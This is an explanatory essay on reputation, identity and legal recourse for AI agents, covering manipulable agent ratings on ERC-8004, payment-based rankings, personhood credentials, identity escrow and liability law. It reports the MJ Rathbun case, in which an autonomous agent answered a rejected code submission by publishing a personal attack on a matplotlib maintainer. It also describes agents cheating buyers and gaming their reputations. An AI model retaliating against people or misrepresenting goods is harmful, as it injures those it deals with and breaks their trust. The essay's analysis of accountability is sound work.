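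A better reputation brings more future business, but it also increases how much its holder could gain by cheating. Gatta and colleagues prove that under some conditions the temptation to cheat grows as the record improves. People have exploited trust this way without agents. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor did harmless work on it until the project made them a co-maintainer, and then added a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024.

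One remedy is to require each agent to put up a stake that grows with the business it handles, and that it loses if it cheats. In the example, a £700 stake would cancel the immediate gain from cheating, though honest agents would have to tie up the same amount. The model follows one identity at a time, but Marta could keep ten spare agents building up clean records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described deters cheating less if spare agents can earn trust in advance.

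### Five agents, one of which cheats

Marta now runs five selling agents on a marketplace, each making 200 sales a year. Four draw complaints on 1 per cent of their sales. The fifth describes worn copies as new and draws complaints on 30 per cent.

If the score belongs to Marta, all five agents show the same complaint rate of 6.8 per cent. Buyers then overrate the risk from the four honest agents and badly underrate the risk from the fifth. But Marta can't get rid of the record, so she has a strong reason to find the dishonest agent and stop it. She also loses some privacy, because anyone who sees the shared record can tell that the agent selling her novels and the one selling her old medical equipment have the same owner. Taking the score to another marketplace would require linking her codes at the two services, which personhood credentials are designed to prevent.

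If each agent has its own score, buyers see four agents at 1 per cent and one at 30. Of the three options, this one gives the best prediction as long as the agents stay the same. But Marta can delete the fifth agent and start a sixth, which will look like any other newcomer.

The score could instead belong to the company that runs the agents. Suppose a small company hosts five agents for each of 20 customers, including Marta, and the other 95 agents behave like her honest four. The company's complaint rate is 258 in 20,000, or about 1.3 per cent. This average almost hides the cheating agent and makes the others look slightly worse. If the marketplace blocks the company after a bad fraud, 19 innocent customers also lose their agents.

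A company-wide score makes more sense when the model is at fault. If an update led all 100 agents to describe worn books as new, the company's record would show the change within days, and only the company could fix the model.

| Score belongs to | Honest agents show | The cheat shows | What somebody must verify | Way to escape a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.8% | 6.8% | That all five agents belong to one unique person | Rent someone else's credential |
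| Agent | 1% | 30% | That the model, instructions and memory are those that earned the score | Start a new agent |
| Operator or model provider | 1.3% | 1.3% | Which company ran the agent or supplied the model, and whether it or the customer caused the fault | Move to another company |

The requirements in the agent's row are the hardest to meet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A name or a wallet address shows very little of this. The operator's row requires a trustworthy record of Marta's instructions to separate the company's fault from hers, and she may not want a marketplace to read that record.

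Kalu and colleagues propose a system for rating the security skills of open-source contributors, which could rate a human, an agent, or a human and an agent together. Rating the pair would suit Marta's case, because it would show that the trouble comes from her fifth agent without letting her disown that agent. They say the system first needs stable identities for agents.

### Ethereum's public register of agents

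The largest experiment so far gives scores to agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a draft standard for the blockchain Ethereum that would let agents find and judge strangers without a central authority. It has three public registers:

1. The identity register gives each agent a number, which points to a file describing its services.
2. The reputation register stores ratings from the agent's clients.
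3. The validation register is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the same job again.

A later version of the design, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, turned each agent's number into a token that its owner can transfer. It limited ratings to 0–100 and required the agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, but acknowledged that fake clients could still inflate scores. The version that went live in January 2026 has neither rule. Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator may post almost any number, with labels of their choice.

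Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so Marta could sell her best-rated agent with its record, and the buyer could change its model. In a forum thread called *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rated agent may not perform the same way after a sale.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every agent registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. The dataset included about 173,000 agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed any service. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Some ratings were actually revenue figures, so an average could mix scores out of 100 with dollar amounts.

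A plain average is also very easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this trick, but the typical agent had so few ratings that one perfect score could still lift it to 90. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent. There was little to gain from doing it, since the median agent there had received only 70 cents in payments.

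To look for fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They found that 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base shared a source of money with other reviewers. Without these reviewers' ratings, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have none.

A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner, just as it didn't for the linked x402 wallets. But some of the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels. They weren't all promoting their own agents. Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this looks like automated rating for its own sake.

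The scores seem to predict little. For agents registered on several blockchains, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's score on one and its score on another. The developer behind *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has an agent with three numbers and three scores, and nothing on the blockchains proves that they belong to the same agent. Most agents have no score. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95 per cent of those on Ethereum had no client ratings by 9 June, although agents may do a lot of work that is never recorded on the blockchain.

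Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, replacing the average with a median, and limiting each principal's influence instead of each wallet's. A one-per-person credential would be useful for the last of these, because it would stop Marta from praising her own agent through 50 new wallets. It wouldn't stop her from deleting an agent with bad ratings. Another draft standard, *ERC-8259*, would make that costly by requiring agents to put up collateral when they register.

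### Ratings based on payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews with records of what buyers have paid for. The researchers work at the stablecoin company Circle and used data on 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol for payments by software.

Suppose Marta's buying agent has paid a translation service $10. Another buyer has paid the same service $4 and a map service $6. In the basic version of Anduin, this gives the map service $4 of support in Marta's rankings, the smallest of the three amounts. The map service can invent buyers and have them pay it as much as it likes, because it gets the money back. But each fake buyer must also pay the translation service, and the map service doesn't get that money back. Its score can't exceed the $10 that Marta's agent has spent, however many buyers it invents.

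Ramji and colleagues tested the method on buyers who later tried a new provider. Their most accurate version put the buyer's eventual choice at the top of its ranking in 23.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks, manipulating a rating cost 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent under a common method that counts how many similar buyers use a provider.

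These tests show how well the method predicts what people buy, not whether they were satisfied. The data may also include the kind of self-payments Ling and colleagues found on x402. The protection assumes the attacker doesn't own the translation service.

*AgentValve* (2026) points out that even an accurate seller rating doesn't limit how much a buyer may lose if the seller cheats. It proposes using trust between agents to limit the amount at risk.

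### Does it matter who types?

Some people think a service needs to track only the person behind the agents. Malolan (2025), in *We are thinking about Proof of Personhood wrong*, argues that services should assume software does everything and use proof of personhood as "an anchor of scarcity". If that proof relies on an iris scan, a banned spammer can't easily return by buying another account. He also wants services to share their lists of banned people. His company, Reclaim Protocol, sells ways to prove facts about oneself online, so it would benefit if services followed his advice.

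The argument works well against deliberate abuse, as long as the abuser can't cheaply rent someone else's credential. It works less well for honest mistakes, because agents make many more transactions. If Marta's 40 agents each make ten sales a day and get one sale in 1,000 wrong, she will have an unhappy buyer every two and a half days. A rule that bans people after three complaints would remove her in about a week. Someone who makes ten sales a day by hand, with the same error rate, would last about 300 days. Shared lists would keep Marta out of other services too. A service could judge sellers by complaints per sale and ban them only for fraud.

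Critics can also reply that making accounts scarce deters misconduct but doesn't help buyers predict how a new model will perform. Marta's fear of a ban gives her a good reason to test a new model before she uses it, so her record is still some evidence of how carefully she will choose. But a buyer can't learn from it how well the new model grades books, and Marta may not know either. Someone buying a £4 paperback may only need the seller to have a lot to lose. Someone who hires an agent to translate a medical report needs to know that the translation will be right, and punishing the agent's owner later won't help much.

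A marketplace could keep both functions by splitting the record. Penalties would stay with Marta, while the predictive score would reset whenever her agent's model changed. She would have a reason to hide a switch to a worse model, so the AI company would have to sign a statement of which model version was used for each sale.

The marketplace could also make test purchases after a change. Ten would almost certainly expose Marta's fifth agent, which would complete all ten without a complaint only about 3 per cent of the time. Ten tests would be much less useful for detecting a change like the one from Gemma to GLM. At the rates Kang and colleagues measured, Gemma would complete ten without breaking a rule about 75 per cent of the time and GLM about 53 per cent. To detect a difference that small in a reasonable time, the marketplace would have to combine results from many sellers who use the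 same model. It would still need Marta's own record to tell whether her instructions were making the agent worse.

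## Can an injured party reach someone answerable without ending anonymity?

Marta's buyers chose to deal with her agents and can complain to the marketplace if something goes wrong. An agent can also harm someone who never agreed to deal with it. That person may want money, a retraction or just for the agent to stop, and has to find someone who can make that happen.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

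In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the submission as clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published an 1,100-word blog post about him. DiResta recounts that the agent complained of gatekeeping, called him weak and insecure, and commented on other work it had found on his website.

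Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, though it doesn't show whether somebody had told it to retaliate against critics. He called the agent "untraceable" and asked anyone running OpenClaw to check whether it was theirs.

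The operator then contacted him anonymously and, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts, and it switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

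Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it and pretended to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet. He got the agent stopped without learning the operator's name, but only because the operator chose to write to him.

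He contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter used AI while covering the story and published made-up quotations attributed to him. In that case, readers knew whom to blame, the site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised.

### What each check would have changed

Suppose GitHub had required one of these checks before it let the account take part.

| Check | Could GitHub keep the operator from coming back? | Could Shambaugh find out whom to sue? |
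|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Only until the operator bought another | Perhaps, from the phone company's records |
| Personhood credential | Yes, unless the operator got a second one | No |
| Delegation token based on an email account | Only until the operator opened another | Perhaps, from the email provider's records |
| Delegation chain based on a legal identity | Yes | Yes, if whoever holds the name discloses it |

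None of these would have stopped the agent from writing the post. Requiring a human to approve everything before publication might have, since the operator claims not to have read the post. The agent published its blog through GitHub, so a ban there would also have covered the blog, but the agent could have moved to a host that requires no verification.

The second and fourth rows show the conflict. A service-specific pseudonym is enough for GitHub to ban someone, because GitHub only needs to recognise the same person next time. But to sue, Shambaugh needs a person whom a court can send papers to and collect money from. Adler and colleagues concede that lawsuits over harm by agents depend on an identifiable principal, "which a [personhood credential] alone does not achieve", but argue that suspension still discourages careless use. *SoK* (2024), a survey of identity systems in which people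 hold their own credentials, lists recourse beyond blocking as an unsolved challenge for unlinkable designs.

A chain based on legal identity makes a lawsuit possible, but it also creates a record of what Marta's agents bought, read and wrote under her name. The record exists whether or not anyone sues her, and a thief or a government could use it too.

Current law offers a partial solution. An American can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to order a service to hand over its records on that person. GitHub, the AI companies and the operator's internet provider probably all had email addresses, payment details or connection records, so "untraceable" is a little too strong. But a volunteer would need a lawyer and a lot of patience to get those records, and they might lead only to a throwaway email address.

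### A sealed name that a court can open

Identity escrow would make the trail more reliable. Someone checks the operator's name in advance, keeps it secret, and reveals it only under agreed conditions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose a version of this as part of "identity binding", which means checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which the authorities can trace to the owner but most people can't. A trusted intermediary would hold the name, much as an internet provider holds its customers' identities and can reveal them in a criminal investigation.

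An intermediary with a list of names is an obvious target for thieves. Cryptography can avoid the list. One standard method, simplified, goes like this:

1. Marta has a signed credential that contains her identity number, *ID*. Two custodians, perhaps a court office and a civil liberties group, choose secret numbers y₁ and y₂. Together they publish the key Y = g^(y₁ + y₂).
2. When she registers an agent with a service, her phone picks a random number *r* and sends A = g^r and B = ID × Y^r. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *B* contains the number on a valid credential, so that she can't seal a false name.
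3. The service stores *A* and *B*, which mean nothing to it. A second service gets a pair with a different *r* and can't tell that both pairs belong to her.
4. If a court orders it, the first custodian computes A^y₁ and the second computes A^y₂. Dividing *B* by both gives *ID*.

Neither custodian can open a sealed name alone, but anyone who steals both custodians' secrets can open every sealed name they can find, including those for accounts that closed years ago. Escrow also gives up some of the unlinkability that Adler and colleagues require, because the custodians could together link a person's accounts.

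The harder problem is deciding when to reveal someone's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues leave this question open and warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. If Marta's agent posted an anonymous complaint about her landlord, he could sue for libel, learn her name, drop the case and refuse to renew her lease.

American courts have dealt with this trick before. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that someone who wants to unmask an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic, identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. An escrow system could adopt the same test, but it would protect Marta only where courts apply it honestly. Which countries' court orders the custodians obey therefore matters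 at least as much as the cryptography.

Escrow also reveals only the person who enrolled. If the operator had rented the credential of Leo, Marta's neighbour, the court would have learned Leo's name instead of the operator's. Leo could at least tell the court who was paying him, if he knew.

### Compensation from someone else

An injured person who only wants compensation may not care who pays. An operator could post a bond, which is money set aside for anyone the agent harms. If Marta's agent does £1,500 of damage and she has posted £2,000, the victim can collect without learning who she is. A service could also hold her name in escrow and reveal it only if the bond doesn't cover the claim.

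Most people could not afford a bond large enough to cover serious harm. Insurance is cheaper because it spreads the cost across many operators. If one agent in 5,000 causes £10,000 of harm in a year, the average cost is £2 per agent, before the insurer's expenses. But an insured operator has less reason to be careful, unless a claim raises the price of the next policy. An operator who can return under a new name would escape the higher price. A pseudonym limited to one per person would let an insurer recognise a customer with past claims without knowing their name.

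*Liability for Distributed AI*, a 1996 article by the lawyer Curtis Karnow, proposed a similar scheme, a "Turing Registry" that would certify programs and charge for insurance according to their risk. The registry would pay without requiring proof of which program was the legal cause of the injury. That would suit an accident involving a dozen agents that had passed work to one another.

A fund would suit Shambaugh less well. Someone would have to decide how much to pay him for being publicly called insecure, and the payment wouldn't remove the post. A fund that pays readily for insults would also attract people who have their own agents insult them.

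### An ID for each running agent

Sometimes an injured party most urgently needs to report the agent to someone who can switch it off. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. A model may have millions of instances running at once, and one may misbehave because of its instructions while the others work well.

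An ID contains a unique identifier and either information about the instance or a link to that information. The information might include documentation of the model, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this instance or that it created. The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, signs the ID and has to bind it to the agent's output. Otherwise, another agent could copy a genuine ID and behave badly under it.

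In one of their examples, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several forums. Each forum reports the same ID to the deployer, which investigates and can shut the agent down and notify its user. The forums never learn who the user is. If a system like this had covered MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh could have asked for help on the first day instead of appealing to the operator through his blog.

In another example, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates other agents to make the calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police get a warrant for the deployers' records and follow the links from the callers to the original agent and its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues admit that investigators could probably have traced the internet addresses anyway, so here the IDs would mostly save time.

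The proposal depends on a deployer, and MJ Rathbun didn't have one in the proposal's sense, because its operator ran it independently and used several companies' models. Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. Such an ID would show that the same agent had returned, but an injured party couldn't use it to trace the agent to a person unless the service also checked the operator.

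They recommend limited experiments in which agents without an ID can still use services, perhaps at a lower rate. They think requiring IDs makes most sense where agents move large sums or contact people. Even an ID without a name could expose an agent's user, since a deployer's database could connect it to an account, and a long record of the agent's activities may reveal who the user is.

Scientific publishing could go further because researchers already sign their work. *AICID* (2026) proposes a public ID for each AI system credited as an author. The person who registers the system must log in with an ORCID, the number many researchers use to identify themselves. Readers can then see who is responsible if a paper contains invented data. But Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that readers cannot reliably verify a claim to a particular ORCID, so both the log-in and any check made when the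 ORCID was issued matter.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Finding the operator helps an injured party only if the law makes the operator responsible. Agency law determines when one person (the principal) is responsible for what another (the agent) does on their behalf. The principal is bound by acts the agent had permission to do, and by acts that outsiders reasonably believed were permitted because of something the principal said or did.

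These rules are about human agents and companies, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Two rulings are consistent with the view that an agent's acts belong to its user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool, but that ruling concerned who accesses a computer under the hacking law, so it doesn't settle who pays for harm.

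Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. So if Marta tells her agent to buy 20 atlases and it orders 200, she may have to pay. She has a better argument if the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake. Under a model law that the United Nations published in 2024, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that. A delegation token helps Marta's case, because a wholesaler that has seen a £300 limit can hardly claim it thought a £3,000 order was authorised.

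Shambaugh never made a contract with anyone. To win a libel case, he would have to show that the agent's posts made false statements of fact. "Insecure" is an opinion, but he says the posts also contained obvious factual errors. He would then have to show that the operator was at fault, which is fairly simple if the operator directed the attack. If the agent acted alone, he would have to argue that the operator was careless to let software publish unread posts about real people, with a personality file that included the instruction "Don't stand down". Carelessness is not enough under American law if the plaintiff is a public figure, who must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It isn't obvious how to apply that standard to an operator who never read the posts.

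Records could decide such a case. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that logging a user's explicit approval makes responsibility easier to assess. The log could also clear an operator whose agent was hijacked by a stranger.

### Making the developer pay

Making the company that built the model liable would give a victim someone to sue without unmasking the operator, since the company usually has a known address. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Congress is considering, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They call the draft the strongest of three current bills on advanced AI, but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

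The proposed AI safety legislation is still far from being law. When its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November, one of them said they were still seeking advice on the text (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate proposal reported in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu, 2026).

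The MJ Rathbun case would test such a law. The law would have to specify whose intent determines whether an attack was "unintended", because the developer might escape liability if the operator wanted the attack. Shambaugh would also have to find out which company's model wrote the post. If the model was one that anyone can download and run at home, its developer couldn't have watched or stopped it.

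Developer liability may not preserve anonymity for long. A company that pays for harm caused by its customers' agents will want to recover the money from careless customers or refuse to serve them. The easiest way to do both is to check every customer's identity at sign-up. The AI company would then know the operator's name, even though the victim would no longer need it.

### How a number for pensions became an ID

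Critics of wide credentialing worry about how credentials will be used once a system works. DiResta, who supports personhood credentials, cites the US Social Security number as a warning. The government introduced it in 1936 to keep records for a pension scheme, and the card carried a notice that it was not for identification. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it in any new system that needed to identify people. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and a 1970 law required banks to collect it. Private companies also adopted it because nearly everyone already had one.

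A personhood credential wouldn't repeat this exactly, because service-specific pseudonyms are supposed to stop companies from combining their records, as they can with a Social Security number. But cryptography can't stop more and more services from demanding a credential. The use of escrow could expand more easily, because a legislature could let custodians reveal names for tax or immigration cases without any change to the code.

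As more services demand a credential, being unable to get one does more harm. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. In India, failed checks in the biometric ID system Aadhaar have reportedly kept eligible people from food rations and welfare. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Bans also become harsher, since someone who broke a forum's rules by accident can no longer start again with a new account.

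Issuers also gain power because they can choose which services to support. DiResta points out that private issuers profit when more services require their credentials, and she warns of a "personhood oligopoly" in which a payment company insists on credentials from one issuer. A customer whom that issuer rejects may be able to appeal only to a support desk.

In a November 2025 survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of the Americans surveyed were willing to use a credential for finance or medicine, compared with about a quarter for social media. DiResta gave these results before the survey's release, and people's answers about a product few have tried may not predict what they will do, but the difference is large. Banks and hospitals already know their customers' names, so people would give up little anonymity by using a credential there.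 MJ Rathbun's attack took place on a code-sharing site and a blog, where people often use pseudonyms and a credential would change much more.

### Optional credentials and several issuers

Defenders reply that a credential needn't become a checkpoint if people can refuse it. Adler and colleagues want it to unlock extra features instead of basic access and note that it could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. DiResta would leave much of the internet open to anonymous and unverified users and ask for stronger proof in places like banks. People should be able to reveal only what a service needs and have more than one way to qualify. If there are several issuers, a person rejected by one can try another, and no company can set the terms for everyone.

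She also mentions existing safeguards, such as the log in Estonia's identity system that shows citizens who has looked at their data and when. Custodians of sealed names could publish how many they open and notify each person afterwards.

Critics can fairly answer that optional credentials don't always stay optional. Adler and colleagues expect unverified agents to attract suspicion, and a project with too many pull requests may stop reading those without a credential. The Social Security number became universal even though no single law made it so. A legal ban on requiring credentials for certain services would be a firmer safeguard than a promise from the issuers.

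Using several issuers also makes victims less certain of redress. If one issuer checks names carefully and another seals whatever name an applicant types, careless operators will choose the second issuer. A service that wants victims to be able to sue has to reject the weak issuer, which leaves its users with fewer choices.

An optional scheme would help Marta show strangers that somebody answers for her agents. It would do little about another agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator could decline the credential and keep the agent running. Matplotlib could refuse code from agents without a credential, but that rule would have required the same rejection that led to the attack.
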